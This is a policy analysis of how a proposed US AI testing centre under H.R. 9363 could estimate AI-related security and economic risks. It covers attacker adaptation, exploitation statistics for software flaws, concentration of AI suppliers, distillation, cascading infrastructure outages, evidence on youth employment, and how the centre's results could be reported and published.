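Attackers may also react to the risk assessment. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical attacker who avoids the attacks that the defender ranks as most likely, expecting strong defences there. Any ranking that this attacker knows about is therefore wrong. Keeping the ranking secret would help, but not if the attacker also knows things that the defender does not.

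Brown and Cox showed this with a hypothetical attacker choosing between two attacks, A and B. A has a 30% chance of success and B has 60%, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can concentrate on one target, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target. Defending B seems best under the formula because B looks like the attacker's better option. But attackers may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work. The table shows the expected deaths, calculated from the example's probabilities.

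| What the attacker can learn before choosing | Expected deaths if the defender protects only B | Expected deaths if the defender splits the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would each work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the option with the best worst case, which is to split the budget. This approach, called robust optimisation, requires a set of plausible situations but not their probabilities. If the attacker learns nothing, however, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more deaths than protecting B. An AI system that lets attackers easily check whether a plan will work would move them down the table, so better AI is a reason to spread defences more widely.

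Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the formula in an exchange in the journal *Risk Analysis*, calling expected harm a useful first approximation. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a terrorist attack or a pump failure, and that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know. Ezell also objected that toy examples do not prove that the alternatives would work on real problems.

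Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. They also warned against relying on impressive accuracy figures. The developers of a military system for forecasting crises found that a naive model could nearly meet their targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision, largely by predicting no change. It would have missed the start and end of every conflict, the events that mattered.

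Brown and Cox are right about the logic, and their objection applies most strongly to rare attacks by determined groups, such as an attempt to release a pathogen. It is weaker for common crimes such as ransomware. Thousands of ransomware attacks take place each year, and no single criminal's decision changes the total much, so past rates are a reasonable starting point.

Criminals also adapt, though. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates before a police operation in early 2024, and a leak showed that it had 75 in early 2025. Over roughly the same period, the number of active ransomware groups rose from 68 to 95. An estimate based on records from 2023 would have gone out of date within a year or two.

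Ezell also has a point about scale. To model an attacker's best response to each possible defence, analysts must assume what the attacker wants and knows, and those assumptions can be as unreliable as a guessed probability. A sensible compromise is to use the formula for common attacks and, for rare ones, to check whether a decision still looks good under several assumptions about the attacker.

### Graded judgements

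Analysts who don't trust a single number can use broad grades instead. American intelligence agencies have a standard scale on which "unlikely" means a 20% to 45% chance and "likely" means 55% to 80%. They state their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the evidence. New evidence is more likely to overturn a judgment of "unlikely" made with low confidence than one made with high confidence.

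The UK government's National Risk Register sorts threats into five grades of impact and five of likelihood, which are wide bands such as 0.2% to 1% and 1% to 5%. It covers the next two years for malicious attacks and the next five for accidents and natural hazards, because analysts know less about what attackers will do in the longer term. Murray and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI, a ten-level risk matrix that combines grades of severity with wide bands of likelihood.

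Grades suit the evidence on many AI risks better than a figure such as $720 million does. A centre could report a 1% to 5% chance of a certain kind of attack within two years, with low confidence, and explain why. But wide grades can hide the change the centre is supposed to measure. If AI doubled the chance of an attack from 2% to 4%, the grade would stay the same. The centre could avoid this by giving both the grade and its best estimate of how much AI had changed the chance.

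The National Research Council advised against merging very different risks into a single measure, because the science did not support it, and recommended comparing them side by side. The same advice would suit a centre that has to cover hacking, pathogens and economic security, even though grades make it tempting to put every risk on one chart.

### Correcting estimates with events

Whatever form the estimate takes, analysts should check it against what happens. In the worked example, they predicted four successful attacks a year without AI and 14.4 with it. Suppose investigators record five in a year of widespread AI use. If they see every attack, and attacks occur independently, a count of five is about 54 times as likely at a rate of four a year as at 14.4. The analysts should conclude that AI has made much less difference than they expected.

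But if only a third of victims report attacks, the predictions for recorded attacks fall to 1.3 and 4.8. The same count of five is then about 19 times as likely under the higher prediction, which reverses the earlier conclusion. Before incident data can be used to correct a risk estimate, someone has to find out what share of incidents the data includes, for example by surveying a random sample of companies.

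A bill in the House would create a national source of such data. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme, run by NIST in consultation with CISA, for reporting and tracking the vulnerabilities and failures of AI systems. The programme would support common definitions and a national database. The definitions may be the most valuable part, since the ransomware figures are hard to compare when one source counts scans and another counts break-ins.

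Because reporting would be voluntary, a rise in reports could mean that there are more flaws or that more people are willing to report them. The database would also be more useful for tracking attacks on AI systems than attacks that use them. A company knows what to report when it finds a flaw in its chatbot, but after a break-in it may not know whether the intruder used AI.

Developers can see that a customer asked for help with an exploit, but usually not whether the customer used it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues, covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. CAISI prepared the report from three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and a review of the research. According to RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*, the report sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations,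 human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The security and large-scale impacts categories matter most for estimating risk.

The report also identified gaps in standards and data sharing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems*. The gap in data sharing matters more here, because learning how often AI contributes to an attack requires matching developers' records with victims' records. For open-weight models that people run on their own machines, there are no developer records to match.

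### The surge in software flaws

Software flaws are a real test of how well people can predict harm from AI's growing abilities. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that, by the security company VulnCheck's count, the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another count gave 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

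In the data so far, attacks have not risen in step with known flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the number of newly published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number of flaws that attackers were newly found to be using rose by only 10%, to 495. That was 1.4% of the number published, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. In both 2024 and 2025, a little under 200 flaws came into use within a month of publication, and the figure for 2026 was about the same. The supply of known flaws apparently did not limit attacks.

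VulnCheck still put the share at about 1.4% in November, according to Cornelißen. Because the total had grown, the same share meant that attackers had used more flaws. If 1.4% held for all 100,222 flaws, attackers had used about 1,400 of them, nearly three times the count at the end of June.

Google's figures also show an increase. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. Google's total is much smaller than VulnCheck's, presumably because Google counts fewer kinds of case, so the trend within each series is more informative than a comparison between them.

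Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI. This suggests that attackers are about as likely to use AI-found flaws as others, although with only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The figure covers flaws that researchers reported, so we can infer little from it about any that criminals found with AI and kept secret.

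All of these counts could rise later, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published. The counts also leave out harm, since a flaw that affects a single company counts the same as one that affects thousands. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) makes a related point about the severity scores companies use to decide what to fix first. A score rates the flaw itself, much as a benchmark rates a model, but a company also needs to know whether attackers are using the flaw and what they could reach through it.

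Forecasts of the number of flaws were also inaccurate. In the middle of the year, FIRST, an international association of security teams, found that the count was running more than 46% above its original forecast. It then predicted about 66,000 flaws for 2026, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The actual count passed that figure months before the year ended. Counting published flaws is far easier than predicting attacks, yet experts with years of data were wrong by more than a third within five months. Because FIRST had published a number, anyone could see the error, and its forecasters could look for the assumption that caused it.

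## Measuring economic security risks

H.R. 9363 also requires the centre to measure "economic security risks", so an estimate of the damage from AI-assisted hacking would cover only part of the mandate. The bill doesn't define the phrase, and people have used it for very different things. Takshashila Institution's *Economic Security with American Characteristics* cites a 1936 definition that concerned threats to people's incomes and jobs. A centre that followed it would count lost jobs. Another definition, from 2025, concerns disrupted supplies of critical goods, the outflow of advanced technology and overreliance on other countries, so following it would mean studying suppliers and stolen technology.

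### How US law uses the phrase

The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, which Congress passed in 2001, defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would severely damage the country's security, its "national economic security", or public health or safety. Congress listed economic security separately from security but did not define it. Senator Warner's July 2026 bill uses the same definition of critical infrastructure and also uses "national economic security" to define a frontier model, again without explaining the term. Agencies have had trouble applying the 2001 wording. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* listed defining and identifying such infrastructure as an enduring concern.

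The broadest use is in section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten to impair national security. The U.S. Code's *Safeguarding national security* section requires officials to consider unemployment, lost government revenue and lost skills or investment when deciding whether a "weakening of our internal economy" could impair national security. In a 2001 steel investigation, officials said "national security" could include the "general security and welfare of certain industries" beyond those that defence needs, according to Heritage Foundation's *President Should Reject Flawed Commerce Report on Steel Tariffs*.

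Commerce found no threat in that investigation, so a broad reading doesn't always lead to a finding of one. But such findings have become much more common. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026) counts 24 investigations or related actions between 1962 and 1995, eight of which found a threat. In President Trump's first term, Commerce completed seven investigations and found a threat in six. In his second term, all nine investigations that he has announced as finished found a threat. The threats may have grown, or officials may be reading the law more broadly. Section 232 doesn't define "national security", so outsiders can't easily tell which.

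The law on foreign investment is narrower on paper. It lets an interagency committee, CFIUS, review foreign purchases of American businesses. Its definition of critical infrastructure refers to effects on "national security" and does not mention economic security. Under the statute, definitions in other laws do not settle what counts. In practice, according to Takiguchi's *Economic Security as National Security* (2026), CFIUS has become more assertive as officials' idea of national security has widened. The paper also describes barriers that keep courts from reviewing the merits of a president's decision to block a deal.

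Executive Order 13873 (Federal Register, 2019) deals with communications technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control. Its tests include an undue risk of sabotage and an undue risk of "catastrophic effects" on critical infrastructure or the digital economy. An American company's loss of customers to a cheaper Chinese product would probably not meet either test.

### What the mandate could cover

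The text of H.R. 9363 from the House Science Committee gives some support to a narrow reading, in which economic security covers only security threats that cost money. Where the bill describes tests of risks to "national security or economic security", its only examples are cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The annual report must also focus on the capabilities that matter most for national security. But the bill's opening order lists economic security risks next to national security risks, and courts usually assume that Congress includes each word for a reason. Under the narrow reading, the bill would hardly need to mention economic security.

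Four kinds of risk come up repeatedly in these laws and definitions. On a narrow reading, the centre would measure economic harm that an adversary could cause or exploit, while a broad reading would cover any serious damage to the economy from AI, whether or not an adversary was involved.

| Risk | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on foreign or few suppliers | Only suppliers that an adversary controls or could cut off | Also reliance on a few American companies |
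| Theft of technology | Theft by or for foreign adversaries | Also theft by ordinary competitors |
| Disruption of infrastructure or finance | Deliberate attacks | Also accidents and faulty AI systems |
| Sudden loss of jobs or industries | Only if defence loses skills or production it needs | All large losses |

The broad reading has no obvious limit. *CRS: Economics a Growing Factor in National Security* (Aftergood, 2011) quotes a Congressional Research Service report as saying that almost every economic issue before Congress affects national security. If so, the director could justify studying almost anything, and a budget of $20 million would cover little of it. *When Economic Security Meets Economic Statecraft* (Lyngaas, Shatz and colleagues, 2026) lists clarity of purpose as one of four principles for policy in this area. The director could provide some of that clarity by publishing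 a list of the risks the centre will measure, with a reason for each.

### Dependence on suppliers

CAISI already measures dependence on Chinese AI to some extent, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to assess the adoption of foreign systems. In September 2025, CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had increased by nearly 1,000% since January. The increase was from a low base, since DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made it famous, only in January.

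Comparing downloads is fairer when the models are the same age. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek's R1 had at that age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. These figures imply that gpt-oss, the only American model of the three, had more than twice as many downloads as R1 in its first month.

Another measure is how many modified versions of a model people have built. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 on Hugging Face by March 2026, more than any other family, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China. CAISI had noticed the same trend in 2025. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that, by some measures, modified versions of Chinese models already outnumbered those of the major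 American developers' models combined.

Neither the number of downloads nor the number of modified versions is a good measure of how much the economy relies on a model. One company may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers, while a student's script may download it every night without using it. Many modified versions are experiments that nobody else runs. The most widely used closed models do not appear in the counts, because nobody can download them. A better measure would be the share of businesses, or of their AI spending, that relies on each supplier. The Census Bureau has asked businesses since 2023 whether they use AI, and it could also ask whose models they use. Some would not know, because the model is inside a product they bought.

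With market shares, analysts can calculate a concentration index. The usual one, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Suppose four suppliers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of business spending on AI models. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, here 3.3. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

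The index was designed for competition policy, and it leaves out much of what matters for security. It stays at 3,000 whether the supplier with 40% is in California or in Beijing, so the centre would have to report the adversary's share separately. It also doesn't show whether companies share a supplier further up the chain. If all four companies relied on chips from a single manufacturer, their index would still be 3,000, although the index for chips would be 10,000.

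Customers are less dependent on a supplier if they can easily switch to another. A company that sends requests to a closed model over the internet loses service as soon as the supplier cuts it off, but may be able to switch to a competitor within days. A company that runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers can keep running it even if the developer stops supporting it, though it would lose updates and still have any weaknesses the developer left in the model. A high download count for Qwen is therefore weak evidence that China could shut down American businesses.

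A testing centre could directly measure how hard it is to switch from Chinese to American models. It could take 20 common business applications, replace the Chinese model in each with the best American alternative, and record the hours of work required and the changes in error rates and running costs. This would fit the centre's skills better than estimating market shares. In December 2026 the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, so businesses that want to run their own models would probably lose some quality by switching.

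### What the cheaper model costs

Luong argues that Chinese developers' low prices and open models attract users, who improve the models and so attract more users. If Chinese models are cheaper for the same work, dependence on them will probably grow, so the centre needs a reliable cost comparison.

In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI compared the model's costs with those of one American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI had ruled out American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, and GPT-5.4 mini was the only one left. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

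The range is wide partly because the two developers each charge different prices per million tokens for new input, input the system has stored from an earlier request, and output.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Stored input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Reading a new 100,000-token document and writing a 1,000-token summary would cost about 18 cents with V4 and about 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Reading a 1,000-token maths problem and writing 10,000 tokens of working would cost 3.7 cents with V4 and 4.6 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A law firm that summarises documents and an engineering company that solves maths problems could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model is cheaper, even if both models used the same number of tokens for each task.

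CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved. This avoids rewarding a model for giving up quickly, but it leaves out money spent on failures. Suppose model A costs $1.00 per attempt and solves half its tasks, while model B costs $1.20 and solves 80%. On the tasks that both solve, A looks 17% cheaper. But a user who pays for every attempt spends $2.00 per solved task with A and $1.50 with B.

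The restriction probably made little difference in this case, because V4 and GPT-5.4 mini had similar success rates on most benchmarks. It would matter a lot in a comparison with GPT-5.5, which solves many tasks that V4 can't. Another concern is that CAISI excluded PortBench, because CAISI's method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. PortBench involves long programming work, which is a large part of what businesses pay for.

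In the 2025 evaluation, by contrast, an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. The change suggests that DeepSeek became more competitive on price in under eight months, but CAISI used different American models and a different set of benchmarks, so the two results don't establish a trend. To measure one, the centre could choose a fixed set of tasks and report each quarter the lowest price at which an American model and a Chinese model can complete it. The centre should include the cost of failures and note which prices look like temporary discounts, because a developer can cut its prices overnight, and a government might subsidise the cut to make foreign customers depend on its companies.

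### Theft of technology

Model extraction is the form of theft most specific to AI. Developers call it distillation when the copier trains a new model on the original model's answers. A bipartisan House bill would have NIST write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Senator Warner's bill describes foreign efforts to copy a model's technical capabilities as a way to gain an unfair economic advantage.

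Similarity between two models is weak evidence of copying. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek said it trained the base version of its V3 model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding text from other models in the final phase of that training. But it had noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek has an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. A test that found OpenAI's phrasing in a Chinese model therefore could not distinguish deliberate copying from careless web scraping.

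Account records are better evidence. A developer can look for groups of accounts that share payment details or network addresses and send huge numbers of varied questions. The centre could ask developers to report such campaigns in a standard form, with the number of accounts, the number of queries and the skills targeted. These figures would come from companies that want protection from foreign competitors, so the centre should check a sample of the records itself. Developers can also miss some campaigns, because a careful copier can buy access through resellers.

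The loss is even harder to value in dollars. Suppose a developer spent $1 billion training a model and earns $10 billion a year from it. A competitor pays $10 million for queries and trains a copy that is nearly as good. The developer still has its model and would have spent the $1 billion anyway, so it would be hard to justify claiming that amount as its loss.

Lost sales are a better measure. If 3% of the revenue moves to the copy for a year, the developer loses $300 million. But some of the customers who switched might have left anyway for another cheap model. If half would have, the copying caused a loss of $150 million. Analysts can't work out that share from sales records, which don't show what customers would have done without the copy. American customers who switch also save money, so the developer's loss is larger than the loss to the American economy.

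For national security, the competitor's gain may matter more than the developer's loss. If the competitor would have reached the same ability six months later without copying, the theft saved it six months. Reporting the harm as time saved is useful because it doesn't require putting a dollar value on the harm. Analysts could estimate the time saved by training one model with the copied answers and another without them, then comparing the difference in ability with the normal rate of progress. The estimate would cover only the ability that the copying transferred, and analysts would learn little from it about how a foreign military might use those six months.

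Thieves may also use AI to steal other companies' designs and trade secrets. Estimates of cyber losses should include those thefts, so the centre would need to avoid counting them twice.

### Disruption that spreads

A power cut also hurts businesses that still have electricity, if their suppliers or customers have lost theirs. The inoperability input-output model, which Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang proposed in 2001, estimates these knock-on effects. It adapts a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed for tracing what industries buy from one another.

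Inoperability is the share of a sector's normal output that it can't produce, from 0 to 1. Suppose an attack directly knocks out 20% of the electricity sector. Telecoms needs electricity, and losing all electricity would cost it 50% of its output, a dependence coefficient of 0.5. Electricity companies need telecoms to control their equipment, with a coefficient of 0.3. If *q*₁ is the final inoperability of electricity and *q*₂ that of telecoms, then:

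*q*₁ = 0.2 + 0.3*q*₂

*q*₂ = 0.5*q*₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *q*₁ = 0.2 + 0.15*q*₁, so *q*₁ = 0.2/0.85, or about 23.5%. Telecoms loses half of that, about 11.8%. Following the damage round by round gives the same answer. When electricity loses 20%, telecoms loses 10%, which makes electricity lose another 3% and telecoms another 1.5%, and so on until the additions are too small to matter.

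To model many sectors, analysts put the coefficients in a matrix *A* and the direct damage in a list *c*, and solve *q* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*c*, where *I* is the identity matrix. They then multiply each sector's inoperability, listed in *q*, by the value the sector normally adds to the economy. If electricity adds $800 million a day and telecoms $1.2 billion, the total loss is about $330 million a day, compared with $160 million if analysts count only the original outage.

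| Situation | Electricity | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% outage in electricity | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| The same, but telecoms' dependence is 0.9 | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| 20% outage in both sectors at once | 30.6% | 35.3% |

The last row is especially relevant to AI. If both sectors relied on the same AI model and it failed, or if AI let one group attack both at once, the losses would be far larger than those expected from an outage in one sector. Dependence on a few suppliers and disruption are therefore linked, and the centre could not estimate either without data on which sectors use which models.

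The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that calculates gross domestic product, publishes tables of what industries buy from one another. Analysts can use these tables to set the coefficients, but purchases are a poor measure of dependence. A telecoms company may spend only a small share of its revenue on electricity and still be unable to operate without it. This matters because the estimated losses can be sensitive to the coefficients. In the second row of the table, raising one coefficient from 0.5 to 0.9 more than doubles the loss in telecoms.

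Losses also depend on how long an outage lasts, so a single coefficient can't describe them. Telecoms companies have batteries, so a power cut may cost them almost nothing if it lasts an hour and nearly everything if it lasts a week. The model also leaves out panic, which makes it least reliable for finance. A bank can lose its depositors because of a rumour about an attack on another bank, even if its own computers are working.

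Laboratory tests could show whether an AI system can help start an outage, but not how far the outage would spread. In 2001, Congress set up the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center to model how disruptions affect connected systems, in the same law that defined critical infrastructure. That law authorised $20 million for the first year. H.R. 9363 offers the same amount per year, which is worth less after a quarter of a century of inflation. The modelling work later moved from the Department of Energy to the Department of Homeland Security, which the new centre would already have to consult.

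The 2001 law also says that disruptions should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable", and most of these qualities can be measured. The centre could report how often attacks involving AI cause outages, how long the outages last and how many people they affect. These figures would be more reliable than a modelled dollar loss and would help analysts correct the model.

### Jobs and industries

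Lost jobs are the hardest of the four risks to fit into a security mandate. On the narrow reading, they would matter only if, for example, shipyards lost welders the navy needed. Under section 232's list of economic factors, substantial unemployment could count in itself, but that law concerns losses caused by imports. Congress may not have had in mind an American company that replaces its staff with an American AI system.

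The evidence so far does not show a sudden collapse in employment. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount showed no discernible fall.

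Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a cause that affects young workers generally, such as a weak economy, although AI could still have worsened the decline in some occupations.

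Much of the disagreement is about the comparison group. Nobody can observe what employment in exposed jobs would have been without AI, so researchers estimate it from employment in less exposed jobs. If each group starts with 1,000 young workers, a 19% gap could arise in very different ways.

| What happened | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs disappeared | 810 | 1,000 | −190 |
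| Other jobs grew | 1,000 | 1,235 | +235 |
| Workers moved from exposed jobs to other jobs | 895 | 1,105 | 0 |

Young people lost jobs overall only in the first row. In the last row, workers who moved out of exposed jobs lowered employment in that group and raised it in the other, so the gap is nearly twice as large as the fall in exposed jobs. A government that took the 19% to mean that a fifth of young workers had lost their jobs could be badly wrong.

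The groups may also differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, so some of those cuts would look like effects of AI in a simple comparison. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing exposed and unexposed workers within the same company, since higher interest rates affect the company as a whole. They can also check whether the groups' trends already differed before 2022. Neither method helps if the company would have cut its programmers first even without AI.

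Researchers usually classify a job as "exposed" by judging which of its tasks AI could do, but employers may not use AI for those tasks. Records of actual use would be better, though companies that adopt AI early are often growing quickly and hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. The most convincing evidence would come from similar workplaces that got access to AI at different times for arbitrary reasons, such as the order in which a large employer installed it.

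For economic security, the speed of job losses may matter more than the total. An economy can absorb the loss of 200,000 jobs over ten years much more easily than the same loss in three months in one region. The centre could watch for sudden changes in unemployment claims by industry and place. Claims data arrive weekly, but they miss the effect that the French study found, because young people whom nobody hires may never qualify for benefits.

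### Whether NIST should do this work

NIST is a sensible home for tests of AI systems, but most of the economic data is elsewhere.

| Risk | Useful data | Main holder |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Business surveys, imports, foreign ownership | Census Bureau, BEA |
| Theft | Account records, criminal cases | AI developers, the FBI |
| Disruption | Purchases between industries, outage records | BEA, Department of Homeland Security |
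| Jobs | Payrolls, household surveys, benefit claims | Department of Labor |

There are 13 federal statistical agencies in nine cabinet departments, according to Brookings' *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics* (2026). The Census Bureau and BEA, like NIST, belong to the Commerce Department, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics belongs to the Department of Labor. These agencies have skills that a centre staffed by computer scientists would take years to build. BEA regularly runs 17 surveys, and about 60% of its employees are economists, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk*.

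H.R. 9363 does not require the director to consult the Treasury, the Department of Labor or any statistical agency. The director may add them, but their omission is another small sign that the drafters intended the narrow reading. Warner's bill at least lets the Treasury secretary choose members of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board.

The statistical agencies couldn't simply take over the work, though. Borges and Reamer, in *A Federal Statistical System for the Age of Economic Security*, drew on a November 2025 workshop whose participants still considered American statistics a global gold standard. But they found that the system covers technological competition and weak points in supply chains poorly, because its main purpose is to help manage the wider economy. Budgets are flat, and fewer people answer surveys. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics'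 headcount had fallen by 20% in a year and BEA's by 25% since 2019. Congress will probably have to fund any new survey it wants on AI suppliers.

The centre's independence could also be questioned, because it would have to support American leadership in AI. That would put it in an awkward position if it found that American AI systems were destroying American jobs. An employment figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics would be more credible, although Borges and Reamer report growing worries about political pressure on the statistical agencies too.

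The bill lets the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the centre to another part of the department or make it a separate agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security has relevant experience, since it runs section 232 investigations and already studies foreign dependence. But it also enforces export controls, which Commerce used against Anthropic's newest models in June. Developers would be less willing to give unreleased models and frank technical advice to an agency that could restrict their sales.

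A better arrangement would leave the centre in NIST and pay other agencies for specific work. The centre would measure how hard it is to replace a foreign model, how much equivalent work costs and how easily somebody can copy a model. The Census Bureau would survey businesses about their suppliers, Homeland Security would model outages, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would track employment. Federal law restricts how agencies use answers that businesses give in confidence for statistics, so Census staff would have to analyse the answers themselves and give the centre only totals. That would be slower than sharing the raw data, but businesses might stop answering if they feared their answers would reach a security agency.

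## Reporting results and using them in decisions

Officials can act on a risk figure if it answers a stated question and is reported with a baseline, an uncertainty interval, an expiry date, and a decision it could change. Suppose a new model, X, takes over a simulated company network in 12 of 40 attempts. The table shows a weak and a better way to report this result.

| | Weak version | Better version |
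|---|---|---|
| Question | Is Model X dangerous? | Can an attacker with one stolen password use Model X to take over a small company's unguarded network? |
| Result | 30% on a cyber range | 30% of attempts succeeded (95% interval 18% to 45%) |
| Baseline | None | The best model that anyone can already download succeeded in 4 of 40 attempts, or 10% |
| Difference | "Significant" | 20 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 37) |
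| Stale after | No date | Six months, or the release of a better open-weight model |
| Decision | "Monitor the situation" | Whether to ask the developer to delay release by a month |

The baseline matters because a delay would prevent only the attacks that criminals couldn't already carry out with the downloadable model. The expiry date is needed because the baseline can change. If somebody releases an open-weight model that succeeds 30% of the time, delaying Model X no longer achieves much, even though its own score hasn't changed.

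Officials can judge whether a result is precise enough once they name the decision it will inform. If they would ask for a delay only when the difference is more than 10 points, they can't decide from an interval of 2 to 37 points. Running 160 attempts with each model instead of 40 would roughly halve the interval's width. If they would ask for a delay even at 2 points, more testing would waste money.

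### What the centre could publish

Under the House Science Committee's text of H.R. 9363, the director "may" publish evaluations of American and foreign systems but is not required to. The publication clause does not mention the separate paragraph on voluntary agreements, so it is unclear whether the clause covers tests done under those agreements.

Information that a company gives the centre is exempt from freedom of information requests, and the centre can't publish it without the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government may use it to regulate the company's related activities.

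The text leaves open whether a test score counts as the company's information. The centre produces the score, but often can do so only because the developer handed over the model. If it does count, a developer could veto publication of a bad score. The centre could avoid this problem by asking developers to agree in advance that it may publish certain scores.

The rules could also make the public record lopsided. The centre doesn't need anyone's consent to publish a bad result for a Chinese open-weight model, but an American developer might be able to keep a bad result for its own model private. In 2026, CAISI assessed three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and used American models for comparison.

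The case for confidentiality is that companies will share more if they don't expect regulators and competitors to read their information. Some of what testers need, such as the reasoning of a model that monitors users, would also help attackers.

American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use those reports to punish them. But the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. H.R. 9363 has no comparable exception for a serious danger.

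A serious finding could lead to no action. Suppose the centre learns from a developer's confidential data that a model can guide novices through growing a dangerous pathogen, and the developer releases the model anyway. The centre has no power to stop the release, can't publish the data, and can't let another agency use it to regulate the developer. The director could warn the National Security Council, but the government would need other evidence before it could act, perhaps from testing the public version after release.

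Congress could fix most of this with a narrow exception that lets the centre pass on findings above a published level of severity and keeps everything else confidential. The centre could also publish yearly totals of the serious problems it found, those developers fixed within 90 days, and those that remain. Because there are only a few leading developers, even totals might reveal who was responsible, but the public would know whether findings led to fixes.

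### Choosing a use for the result

The evidence that officials need depends on what they plan to do with it.

| Use | What the evidence should establish | Cost of acting on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to a developer before release | That the problem is real and the developer can reproduce it | Some wasted engineering time |
| Threshold set in advance | That the model is above or below the line | Depends on what follows from crossing it |
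| Procurement | That the model suits one agency's work | The agency uses a worse product |
| Export controls | That foreign access would add a serious danger | Customers lose the product, perhaps worldwide |
| Court order | Whatever the law requires, to a judge's satisfaction | The developer loses sales, after a chance to contest the evidence |

Advice to a developer needs the least evidence because the developer can check the finding. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day without anyone having to estimate the expected harm first.

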